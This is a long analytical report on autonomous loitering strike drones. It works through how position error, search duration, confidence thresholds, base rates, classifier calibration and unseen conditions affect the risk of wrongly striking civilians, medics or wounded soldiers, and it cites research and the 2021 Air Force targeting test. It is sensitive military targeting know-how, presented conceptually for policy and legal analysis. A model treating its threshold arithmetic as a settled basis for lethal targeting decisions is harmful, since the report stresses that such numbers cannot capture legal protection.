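An error in a drone's estimate of its position can shift the area it searches away from the intended engagement zone. Suppose the error can grow to 2 percent of the distance flown without correction. After 30 kilometres, it may be 600 metres. If the engagement zone is a square with 2-kilometre sides and the drone is 600 metres further east than it calculates, it will search a square 600 metres too far east, and 30 percent of that square will lie outside the intended zone.

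A careful planner could leave a safety margin of 600 metres inside every edge. The usable part of a square zone with 2-kilometre sides would then be a square with 800-metre sides. Its area would be 0.64 square kilometres, or 16 percent of the original 4.

No-strike areas also need a margin, which extends outwards. Suppose there is a clinic in the middle of the same square, and the planner wants no attacks within 200 metres of it. With the position error added, the drone must not attack anything it calculates to be within 800 metres of the clinic. The corners of the usable square are only about 570 metres from the centre, so a planner who applies both margins can't use this drone in this zone.

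A better position estimate would leave more of the zone usable. If the error were 1 percent, the boundary margin would be 300 metres and 49 percent of the square would remain usable, before allowing for the clinic. A bigger zone would also help. A square with sides of 10 kilometres keeps 77 percent of its area after a 600-metre margin, but it covers 25 times as much ground, with more roads and houses to check. There will be some pressure to ignore the margin instead, because the drone's own records show an attack just outside the line as being inside it.

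Crews with good navigation also get locations wrong. The U.S. Air Force lists errors in locating targets, and in relaying the positions of targets or friendly troops, among the causes of friendly fire and civilian casualties in attacks near its own forces. It attributes most such incidents to confusion rather than faulty weapons. A drone that searches alone removes some of the conversations in which those mistakes happen, but a person still has to enter the coordinates.

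### How long the drone searches

The longer a drone searches, the more civilians it is likely to come across. Suppose, in a second invented example, that civilian vehicles enter a zone at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of six an hour. The expected number of arrivals is two during a 20-minute search and 0.5 during a five-minute search. The probability that no vehicle arrives is e^(−m), where m is the expected number and e is about 2.718. The probability that at least one arrives is therefore about 86 percent for the 20-minute search and about 39 percent for the five-minute search.

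These are the chances of meeting a civilian vehicle, not of hitting one. Whether the drone attacks depends on its target list, classifier and threshold, and on whether it has already found something else to attack. The calculation also assumes that the zone is empty when the search begins, that vehicles enter at a constant average rate and that the camera detects every one.

Zones with a road through them are rarely empty. If each vehicle spends ten minutes inside on average, then on average one will already be there when the drone arrives. This raises the chance of meeting at least one vehicle to 95 percent for the long search and 78 percent for the short one, so shortening the search reduces the risk much less than it first seemed to. Vehicles may also travel in groups. If the six came in two convoys of three and the zone started empty, the chance of meeting any in 20 minutes would fall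 to about 49 percent, but the drone would meet three at once if it met any.

Shorter searches don't help if a unit flies more of them. Four five-minute searches at different times of day add up to 20 minutes, which brings the chance of meeting at least one civilian vehicle back to 86 percent. Splitting up the search is useful mainly if somebody checks the road before each launch and holds the drone back when a bus is coming. Any legal limits on area and duration also apply.

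### The argument from an empty zone

One approach is to choose an engagement zone with no civilians. Smith calls distinguishing a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one, the hardest technical problem, and argues that geography therefore matters. A depopulated stretch of the front is very different from a city. The more a commander can assume that anyone moving in an area is hostile, Smith writes, the easier it becomes to justify letting a machine select the targets.

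Placing an engagement zone where few civilians remain reduces the risk of hitting them, and much of the front in Ukraine has lost nearly all its inhabitants. The RAF seems to have relied on similar reasoning when it fired Brimstone missiles near Sebha. A drone that attacks only tanks could also well endanger fewer people than the artillery shells and mines it replaces in the same strip of land, because those weapons don't identify what they hit.

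Somebody has to establish that the zone is empty of civilians, which is difficult when they rarely pass through. Suppose one civilian car passes every two hours on average, at random. A reconnaissance crew that watches for an hour has a 61 percent chance of seeing none, and could easily report the road as unused. The crew would need to watch for six hours to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A strike drone that searches the zone for 20 minutes would have about a 15 percent chance of encountering a civilian car, and over ten such searches the chance rises to 81 percent. People who live under drones also learn to stay indoors and travel when visibility is poor, so aerial surveillance probably undercounts them.

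Some residents stay in front-line towns, often because they are old, ill or caring for someone who is. An evacuation order doesn't make them combatants. Others leave late, when the fighting gets close, which is also when a commander is most likely to send drones. Their journeys are therefore concentrated in the most dangerous hours, whereas the calculation assumed they were spread randomly over the week. The volunteers who drive in to fetch them use vehicles that a classifier would label "minivan".

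The argument is harder to make for medics, because they go where soldiers are wounded. Removing civilians from the zone doesn't reduce the number of medics in it. A no-strike area can cover an aid post if planners know where it is, but not two people carrying a stretcher back to it across a field.

Soldiers who are *hors de combat* are among the enemy troops the drone was sent to find, so choosing a zone empty of civilians does not protect them, and attacks add to their number. For example, a unit might send two drones into the same zone 15 minutes apart, both with "truck" and "infantry" on their target lists. The first hits a truck and leaves two soldiers beside the road, too badly hurt to fight. The second may find them, correctly identify two human figures inside the boundary, and attack. The two men are no longer lawful targets, even though nobody has entered the zone and the settings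 have not changed.

Armies have their own strong reasons to avoid striking friendly patrols. Their doctrine is to tell everyone where the kill box is, which works as long as the message arrives and the patrol knows its own position. Near a contested front, the jamming that cuts the drone's link may also cut the patrol's radio. A unit retreating in a hurry may enter a zone that was clear of friendly troops when the drone took off.

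The empty-zone argument is therefore fairly strong for a drone set to attack only tanks or artillery, during a short search of ground that has been watched recently and for long enough. It gets weaker as the target list widens, and is weakest for "infantry", because the people most at risk of a wrongful attack are then those whose jobs put them at the front. Smith points out that Ukraine has a reason to be careful, since the civilians killed by mistake there are mostly Ukrainian. That gives a Ukrainian commander a motive to check whether a zone is empty, but doesn't make it easier to find out.

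## What a confidence threshold does and cannot do

The engagement zone limits which vehicles a drone can come across, and the confidence threshold helps determine which of those it attacks. The same threshold can lead to mostly correct attacks in one zone and mostly wrong ones in another, although, as a single number, it looks like the most exact of the settings.

### Scores, hits and mistakes

If trucks are on the target list and the classifier labels an object "truck" with a score of 0.83, the drone treats it as a target if the threshold is 0.8 but flies on if it is 0.9. Developers of ordinary detection software usually pick the threshold that scores best on their own test images, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on how such software handles unfamiliar objects. That method does not account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

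Three measures describe the results. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of all other objects that it flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, which is the chance that a given attack is correct.

In an invented example, drones see 1,000 vehicles over many flights, and 20 of them are targets. At a loose threshold, the drones flag 90 percent of the targets and 2 percent of the other vehicles. That makes 18 correct identifications and about 20 false positives (2 percent of 980 is 19.6), so precision is 48 percent. At a stricter threshold, they flag 60 percent of the targets and 0.2 percent of the other vehicles. That makes 12 correct identifications and about two false positives, so precision rises to 86 percent.

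The stricter threshold prevents about 18 wrongful attacks and lets six more targets escape. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the scores of real targets and other objects overlap. A real target half hidden by trees may score lower than a tractor in the open, and any threshold that excludes the tractor then also excludes the target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005), a study from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, bases its model on this trade-off. Only a better classifier or a better view can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

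*A Machine Learning Classifier for Fast Radio Burst Detection at the VLBA* (2016) reports a similar trade-off in sorting possible radio bursts from space. A confidence threshold of 0.9 cut the false-positive rate from 0.03 to 0.004 but left 21 percent of the candidates unclassified. Astronomers can examine those candidates themselves, but a drone without a communications link cannot refer unclassified objects to a person, so any targets among them would count as missed.

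### The same setting in a different place

Now send the same drones, with the same two thresholds, to an area where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets.

| Threshold | Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| Strict | 20 | 12 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Loose | 200 | 180 | 16.0 | 92% |
| Strict | 200 | 120 | 1.6 | 99% |

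Identifications that pass the loose threshold go from being wrong about half the time to being right more than nine times in ten, although the classifier is no better. Only the base rate, the share of targets among everything the drone sees, has changed. The base rate can change just as much within one zone, for instance when an armoured column leaves and the farmers come back.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they hear that a false-positive rate is low. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes developers who made this mistake with software that looks for malicious commands on computers. The software produced far more false positives than they expected because nearly all the commands it examined were harmless. They preferred not to make it much stricter, since human analysts could sort through the alerts and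 a missed attack might be worse. This approach depends on having analysts available to review the alerts.

The term "false alarm rate" adds to the confusion. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), a paper on testing drone-detection systems, defines it as the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the loose threshold has a false alarm rate of 52 percent in the area with 20 targets, even though its false-positive rate is 2 percent. A claim of "2 percent false alarms" in a brochure could refer to either rate.

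The law professor Charles Trumbull gives a starker example in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). An imaginary drone recognises 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 percent of school buses for them. In a zone with 50 armoured vehicles and five buses, 99 percent of the vehicles it flags would be armoured vehicles. With five armoured vehicles and 50 buses, about half of those flagged would be buses.

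Trumbull proposes using the drone at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. The distance reduces the number of buses the drone encounters. At night a bus will probably be empty, so mistaking it for armour does less harm, though the classifier is no less likely to make the mistake. Both measures are sensible for school buses, but near a front line a bus on the road at night may be carrying evacuees.

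### The break-even rule

How high the threshold should be depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with how good a correct one is. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a lawful target, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one, measured on the same scale. An attack brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. If flying on is worth nothing either way, attacking is better only when

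*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If a wrong strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the break-even probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if a wrong strike is four times as bad, and to 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. *Humble Machines* (2022), a paper about software that judges whether people are trustworthy, illustrates the same principle with graphs. As false positives become worse relative to misses, the best threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses.

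By the same formula, anyone who sets the threshold at 0.8 and takes the scores to be true probabilities is treating a wrong strike as four times as bad as a correct one is good. Every threshold implies a comparison of this kind, even if the person setting it never thought about it. In the example with 20 targets, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds six correct strikes and about 18 wrong ones, which is worth doing only if one correct strike outweighs almost three wrong ones. With 200 targets, the same change adds 60 correct strikes and about 14 wrong ones, so it is worth doing unless a wrong strike is more than four times as bad as a correct one is good. A commander who gave the two equal weight would therefore choose the strict threshold with 20 targets and the loose one with 200.

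Testing the classifier cannot determine *B*, the benefit of a correct strike, or *H*, the harm of a mistaken one. The benefit of destroying a gun includes saving the soldiers it would have shelled the next day. A mistake might destroy an abandoned lorry, or it might kill a friendly crew or a family. Soldiers under fire and villagers who use the same road could agree on every fact about the drone and still want different thresholds.

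The rule needs an extra term for a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, because a drone that hits a tractor can't go on to find a tank. Jacques points out in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* that this makes a great difference where real and false targets are mixed. If continuing the search is worth *V*, the drone should attack only when *p* > (*H* + *V*)/(*B* + *H*). As the battery runs down, *V* shrinks towards zero and the calculated threshold falls.

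Kish and colleagues found an extreme form of this. One version of their model maximised the chance of hitting a real target and gave wrong attacks no separate penalty, which amounts to setting *H* to zero. The best policy was then to loosen the threshold throughout the flight and finish by attacking anything, a tactic they call "go for broke". They prevented this by capping the probability of a false attack, and left the "designer or mission planner" to decide what probability is acceptable.

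Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgement such arithmetic can capture. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the law sets no fixed level of certainty and that the level required depends on "the interplay between military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification", which resembles weighing *B* against *H*. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to turning the judgement into code. It argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that whether a person is protected from attack depends on context and cannot be reduced to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a target profile.

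### The score is for the label

The *p* in the break-even rule is the probability that an object is a lawful target. A classifier's score is at best the probability that its label is right, and for a label such as "truck" these two probabilities can differ greatly.

If 60 percent of the trucks in a zone are military and nothing in the image distinguishes them from civilian ones, a perfectly reliable score of 0.95 for "truck" means a 57 percent chance that the object is a military truck (0.95 × 0.6). Raising the threshold to 0.99 raises that chance to 59 percent, and complete certainty that the object is a truck would raise it only to 60. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, the chance must be at least 80 percent for a strike to break even, which no threshold can achieve here. The commander would have to take trucks off the target list, choose a zone with fewer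 civilian trucks or send a system that lets a person look at the target.

The label "infantry" has the same limit, since it also fits soldiers who are *hors de combat*.

### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90 percent

A classifier's confidence score isn't necessarily the probability that its label is correct. A typical classifier first calculates a raw number for each type on its list. A formula called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. With raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car", the score for "tank" is 0.84. Doubling all three raw numbers raises that score to 0.98, although their order and the evidence in the image haven't changed.

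A classifier's confidence scores are "in no way guaranteed" to match how often it is right, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which shows a network whose scores lay too close to 0 and 1. Scores that match well are called calibrated. In an example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detection software copes with new conditions, a calibrated system's identifications are correct about 80 percent of the time when the score is 0.8. Engineers can improve calibration by checking scores against images whose contents they know. If objects that score 0.9 are correctly labelled 60 percent of the time, the software can report 0.6 instead.

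Without that correction, the break-even rule goes wrong even in the easiest case, where every object that fits the label is a lawful target. Suppose a correct strike has a benefit of *B* and a wrong strike does four times as much harm. The rule then requires a probability of 0.8, so a commander who sets the threshold at 0.9 seems cautious. But if only 60 percent of the objects that score 0.9 are targets, attacking one has an expected benefit of 0.6*B* and an expected harm of 0.4 × 4*B*, or 1.6*B*, for a net loss of *B* per attack.

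Calibration also depends on conditions, because snow, smoke, a different camera or new camouflage can change how often a given score is correct. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) confirms that calibration errors are significantly larger on unfamiliar kinds of images. The classifier may become overconfident about one type of vehicle and underconfident about another. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the usual repair needs labelled examples from the new setting. Near a front line, getting those labels would mean finding out what the objects in the latest footage really were, often in places nobody can safely visit.

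Even successful recalibration doesn't help the drone see better. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier work on road scenes that recalibration can make confidence scores match actual accuracy more closely while accuracy still falls in fog. It adds that a threshold chosen on familiar data doesn't guarantee how many objects the system will miss in new conditions. A well-calibrated drone in fog would report lower scores and attack less often, which might tempt its operators to lower the threshold.

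A change in the base rate, the share of vehicles that are targets, can also make confidence scores miscalibrated, even if the weather and the vehicles look exactly as they did in testing. If half the vehicles in a test set are targets, and 90 percent of those scoring around 0.9 are targets, then that score is nine times as common among targets as among other vehicles. In a zone with 20 targets and 980 other vehicles, the odds that a vehicle with this score is a target are 20 × 9 to 980, or 180 to 980. That is a probability of about 16 percent, although the display still shows 0.9.

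### Objects that are not on the list

Softmax divides the whole score among the types on the list, so an object that belongs to none of them can still score highly for one. Developers try to train the software to ignore objects that aren't on the list. *FindMeIfYouCan* notes that when this fails, the software may give an unknown object a label from the list with a score above the threshold.

The most dangerous cases are objects that are missing from the training list but resemble a listed type closely enough for a classifier to accept them with high confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) examine such objects in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. A classifier trained only on military vehicles, for example, might accept a tracked excavator or an armoured ambulance. Raising the threshold helps little if the excavator scores as high as a tank.

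Chen and colleagues instead have the software check whether it has enough evidence for the type it has chosen. On several image collections, this greatly reduced confident mistakes about unknown objects while rejecting the same share of known ones. Some confusion remains because some unknown objects look like known ones. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes the remaining confusion to this overlap rather than to a flaw in how its method measures uncertainty. In *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), the best method found only 39.2 percent of the unknown objects in the hardest set of test images. A commander therefore can't assume that a drone will recognise that an object is unknown.

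### Looking again

A drone's camera takes many pictures as it approaches, so an obvious safeguard is to require the same identification in several of them. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a surveillance system that produced too many false alarms to be usable when it reported every single-frame detection. Its developers made it wait until a detection had persisted over several consecutive frames.

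Requiring the confidence score to stay above the threshold for several frames removes brief errors, such as a shadow that looks like a gun barrel for a fraction of a second. It does much less to prevent errors with a lasting cause. A tractor that resembles a launcher from the south will probably still resemble one in the next 20 frames taken from the south.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured how much voting over several images of the same German traffic sign reduces a classifier's error. The test used series of photographs taken as a car approached each sign, with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added. The classifier mislabelled 7.89 percent of the individual images. A majority vote over the images seen so far lowered the average error to 5.57 percent,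 and by the tenth image the error was 3.69 percent. If mistakes had occurred at the original rate but independently, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

The mistakes weren't independent because dirt on the lens or rain on the sign affected one image after another. Groß and colleagues also tested multiplying the error probabilities together, which assumes independent errors, and found the result "highly overconfident". A drone that treated ten frames as ten independent confirmations would make the same mistake. A view from another side, or a different kind of sensor, would probably be a better check than more frames from the same camera.

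### When nothing passes the threshold

A strict threshold makes a drone more likely to finish its search without a target, so how safe the threshold is depends partly on what the drone is instructed to do in that case.

The drone can keep searching while it has power and remains inside its zone, but a longer search increases the risk to civilians. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that the weapons complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. Paul Scharre noted in a 2023 commentary published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that this requirement had become softer. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do this, whereas the older version required tests to "ensure" it.

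Returning to base saves the drone and harms nobody if it works. It also uses battery the drone could have spent searching or reaching a more distant zone, and somebody has to recover an aircraft carrying a live explosive. For a cheap drone designed for one-way trips, a unit may decide that this isn't worth the risk.

Ditching in an empty field needs less power, but it can leave an unexploded warhead for a farmer or a child to find and lets the enemy recover the electronics. Self-destruction largely avoids both problems if the drone can determine its position and explodes over empty ground. The ICRC wants new international rules to require that people can supervise and deactivate these weapons, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation (making the explosive harmless) where necessary.

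The most troubling option is to strike a fallback target. Rafael, the Israeli maker of the SPICE-250 guided bomb, has said that users must set their own policy on whether the weapon may attack another object if it can't find its assigned target. Sari cites this as evidence that the operator can change how much of the choice is left to the machine. Rafael has also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition.

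A fallback target is normally worth less than the first choice, so under the break-even rule it needs a higher confidence threshold. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as destroying the preferred target is good, the threshold for that target is 0.8. If the fallback is worth a quarter as much and a wrong strike is just as bad, the threshold rises to 0.94. In practice there will be pressure to set a lower threshold for the fallback, because the drone has already flown a long way and will be wasted if it doesn't strike.

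*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), a philosopher's account of what such a weapon would need to know, is more cautious. It argues that a drone may reasonably navigate on uncertain beliefs but needs a higher standard of certainty to attack. If a drone normally checks targets against a human operator and outside intelligence, and loses contact with both, for example because of jamming, its own camera may not be enough to justify an attack. It may then have to withdraw rather than start choosing its own targets.

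### Who chooses the number

The public material on the drones and missiles described so far doesn't give a threshold for any of them, or show whether each target type has its own or how strictly any army has set one. Sari assumes that people fix the "level of certainty" before launch, both for a weapon like the Harpy and for a more flexible one like the SPICE-250. That is a reasonable account of how responsibility ought to be divided, but it doesn't identify the people, who could be the maker's engineers, officials who approve the weapon, a commander or the launch crew.

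Engineers know the test results but not the mix of vehicles on a particular road next week, while a crew may know the road but not how often a score of 0.9 is right. Trumbull wants developers to let operators adjust a weapon's parameters. With an adjustable threshold, a careful unit could raise it before flying near a village, but a unit that has lost five drones in a row without a hit could lower it. If the threshold is locked, neither unit can change it, and the same number applies in every zone.

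Software could also change the threshold by itself during a mission, as in the 2005 Air Force model. Sari warns that if a weapon adjusts its own thresholds or target profiles, it becomes harder to tell whether it is applying a human decision or making a new one. If people set the rule for those adjustments in advance, they still control the policy, but they can't know which threshold will apply to a particular vehicle.

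Published thresholds would be of limited use to outsiders, because a score of 0.9 from one classifier can be less reliable than a score of 0.7 from another. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how often the weapon's identifications were correct in tests, what share of the test objects were real targets, and which civilian vehicles the testers included.

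## Tests of what image recognition can tell from the air

Researchers have published many results on image recognition from the air, but rarely for weapons in service. Most of their tests measure whether software can find a vehicle or a person and identify the type. Few tests cover whose side the vehicle or person is on or whether the law allows an attack, which a commander also needs to know.

### Type, side and status

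Vehicle types differ mainly in shape. A tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun no matter who owns it, so a camera works well for recognising one if enough of the tank is in view.

When both armies use the same Soviet models, a vehicle's design doesn't show which side controls it now. A painted marking may show this, if mud or branches don't cover it and nobody has captured the vehicle since it was painted on. Otherwise, most of the evidence is outside the image, in the vehicle's route, its radio traffic or a report from the unit that owns it.

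Whether the law allows an attack depends more on a person's conduct than on their appearance. A farmer and a fighter may wear the same jacket and drive the same pickup.

Kate Bondar, who studies Ukrainian drones at CSIS, described much the same limit in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Bondar said software can tell a tank, a vehicle and a human apart, "but not more than that". Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

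*Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a test set of 18,421 frames from combat drone videos on Telegram, X and YouTube. The labels divide vehicles into heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and trucks, so a classifier trained on them can't report which side a vehicle belongs to.

Researchers could label the same videos by army instead, but Ukrainian drones filmed most of the Russian tanks, and Russian drones filmed most of the Ukrainian ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the typical picture quality of each army's cameras, and then misidentify a Ukrainian tank filmed by a Ukrainian drone.

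Image size limits what a camera can show about people even more. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies the detection of people in drone images where the median person fills a box 12 pixels wide and 19 high. The drones flew at 60 to 130 metres with thermal cameras, which record heat. If 19 pixels cover someone 1.7 metres tall, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres. The coloured tape that soldiers in Ukraine wear on their sleeves would be about one pixel wide, and a thermal camera doesn't record its colour. A rifle would be several pixels long but less than one pixel thick, much like a shovel. A diving drone's camera records more detail as it gets closer, but by then the drone has only seconds left to break off.

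### How well software finds vehicles and people

Image recognition software draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. Researchers usually report its *average precision*, a percentage that combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of real objects they cover, across all confidence thresholds. A badly placed box around a real tank counts as a mistake. A result of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of attacks would be wrong. Average precision is useful for comparing programs within one test, but it can't predict how a weapon with one fixed threshold would perform.

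*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The team came from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and from companies and institutes in several other European countries. The videos came from a European defence project that keeps them private, so no public program could have been trained on them. The best family reached an average precision of nearly 30 percent, both from the air and from the ground. Extra training on civilian drone images of Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened those from the ground. Every program still performed poorly on small objects seen from above.

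None of these programs was specially trained on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. A weapons maker with its own collection of such images should do much better. The result is a fair guide to what a small workshop would get from free software.

For this test, the researchers had to merge tanks, military trucks, cars and vans into one type called "vehicle" because the software was trained on civilian pictures. A program that couldn't tell a car from a tank could therefore have gotten a perfect score.

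A second TNO team did test whether a program could identify types of vehicle. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) took 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine and labelled them by function, for example as armoured personnel carriers, military trucks or self-propelled artillery. A general-purpose program named the function correctly 81 percent of the time in the first video, 45 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third. Accuracy depended on the quality of the video, so a result from one video may not hold for another.

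The task was easier than a weapon's in one respect, because the vehicles had already been cut out of the frames and the program didn't have to find them. It might also have seen the same public videos in training. But it had no extra training on military vehicles, and Alblas and colleagues were looking for faster ways to discover which conditions make a classifier fail, not trying to perfect this one. Engineers can't try every possible image, so they judge a classifier on a limited sample and may not find a weakness until somebody uses it in weather that makes it fail.

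### New places, weather and cameras

Changing the viewpoint is enough to greatly reduce a detector's performance. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of work, one well-known detector lost 50 percent of its performance when researchers moved it from ordinary photographs to drone images. Another lost 30 percent on aerial images in which people appear very small. Both are older programs, and the survey attributes the losses to flying height and the characteristics of the cameras.

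Moving to a new region also reduces accuracy, even when the camera stays overhead. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in roads, town layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the causes. The researchers, from institutions including Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used generative AI to make labelled aerial pictures for training. They also labelled new real images from New Zealand and Utah. Their method beat training on the original region alone by 4 to 23 percent, so an unadapted detector was losing at least that much. An army could adapt its own detector in a similar way if it had suitable pictures of the new area. Such pictures are easier to get for a front that has barely moved in a year than for a sudden advance.

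*LiG-DETR* (2026) reports tests on drone images in five conditions that the software was not trained on: sun, dusk, fog, night and rain. The new program averaged 29.1 percent, 5 points better than a strong rival. Its scores varied widely with object size, from 57.1 percent on large objects to 39.2 on medium ones and 16.5 on small ones. Another rival did better on small objects, with 18.9 percent, but scored only 37.5 on large ones. Which program is better for a drone therefore depends partly on how far away the drone has to make its choice.

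In one example from *DroneFINE* (2026), a detector used for comparison labelled dumpsters as cars. From above, both are roughly rectangular and about the same size.

Weather can also disrupt a search before the drone tries to recognize its target. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a practice target, a civilian car, and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone that had to find it. Light rain blurred the strike drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the car. In combat, a drone that far off course could easily leave its engagement zone or exceed its time limit.

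The effect of each change is hard to isolate. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing collections of aerial images can't separate the causes, because place, date and other conditions vary together. The European test has the same problem. All of its aerial videos came from a military site in France, and all of its videos from snowy Norway were shot from the ground, so it can't show how snow affects recognition from a drone.

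### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known failure of this kind became public in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the story in its 13 December news round-up.

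The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and it did well when conditions were perfect. It was then given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

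The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One described, and the story doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. It also doesn't give the number of images or explain what counted as accurate, and "maybe about" suggests that the accuracy figure was rounded and recalled from memory. The test is good evidence that a program can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence, but it doesn't show how often that happens. If most of the wrong identifications had scores near 0.9, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped very few of them.

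The shortage of pictures that Defense One described has eased since 2021, when developers had few images of Russian or Chinese missiles from varied angles. The war in Ukraine has produced an enormous amount of drone video, and Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence planned to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it. Artificial training pictures, which Defense One said were increasingly used, have also improved enough for Fang's team to base a whole method on them.

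More training images help most when the new mission resembles the ones already filmed. Bondar says Ukraine's footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras, so software trained on it may not suit a better camera. The footage also shows Ukrainian fields and villages, which makes it poor training for desert missions. Half a million hours of video can't train a classifier to identify trucks carrying civilians unless someone knew at the time which trucks were carrying them and recorded it.

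### When the scores are too low

Simpson's program was overconfident, but software can also be underconfident. Zhang and Su found this with the thermal images of people. The detector itself was good, with an average precision of about 94 percent on images from the collection it had trained on. (That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 percent in the European test, which used different images and unprepared software.)

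They divided the images into three groups by how clearly the people stood out from the background, then measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the scores and how often the detections were right. In the group where people stood out least, the gap was 0.0689, or about seven percentage points. A standard training method meant to reduce the gap increased it to 0.0761. It also increased the gap in the other two groups, from 0.0649 to 0.0733 and from 0.0653 to 0.0682.

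The cause was the definition of a correct detection. The standard method counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the software's box and the true box is at least half the total area they cover. The smallest people in these images fill a box about 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the software's box is two pixels to one side and one pixel too high, the shared area is 2 × 11, or 22 pixels, and the total is 48 + 48 − 22, or 74. The shared area is only 30 percent of the total, so the method treats the detection as a mistake and trains the software to give similar detections a lower confidence score, even though the box is on the person.

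Zhang and Su replaced overlap with a measure based on distance, which doesn't penalise a small shift more heavily when the person is small. Of the detections that had failed the overlap test and had no other person nearby to cause confusion, 84 percent were correct by the new measure. Training with the new measure gave a smaller calibration error than the standard method in all three groups.

The detector's confidence also changed when the researchers pasted the same person onto a different background. Warm pavement and recently driven vehicles can look like a pedestrian at low resolution. A threshold that suits people in a cold field may therefore be too strict or too loose for the same people beside a warm car.

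An underconfident drone mostly misses targets. A crew may lower the threshold to compensate, then leave it there when the drone flies somewhere it is overconfident, which makes false detections more likely. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that engineers can successfully adapt a detector to a new setting without fixing its calibration. Some adaptation methods even train the software on its own high-scoring guesses, so if those scores are unreliable, it learns from its confident mistakes.

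More fundamentally, engineers can calibrate scores only against known answers. For these images, the known answer was whether a person was there. To calibrate a score for "lawful target", engineers would need thousands of images of people reliably labeled as lawful to attack or legally protected. None of the image collections in these studies has such labels. The facts needed to assign them, such as whether a man was a medic or had already surrendered, are often disputed long after a battle.

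### Surrender, wounds and protective emblems

There is little research on recognising protected people, and it is mostly proposals, with an occasional demonstration. Controlled tests that give error rates for recognising surrender or wounds from a drone are hard to find, and none of the detection studies above measured how well its software identified what a person was carrying.

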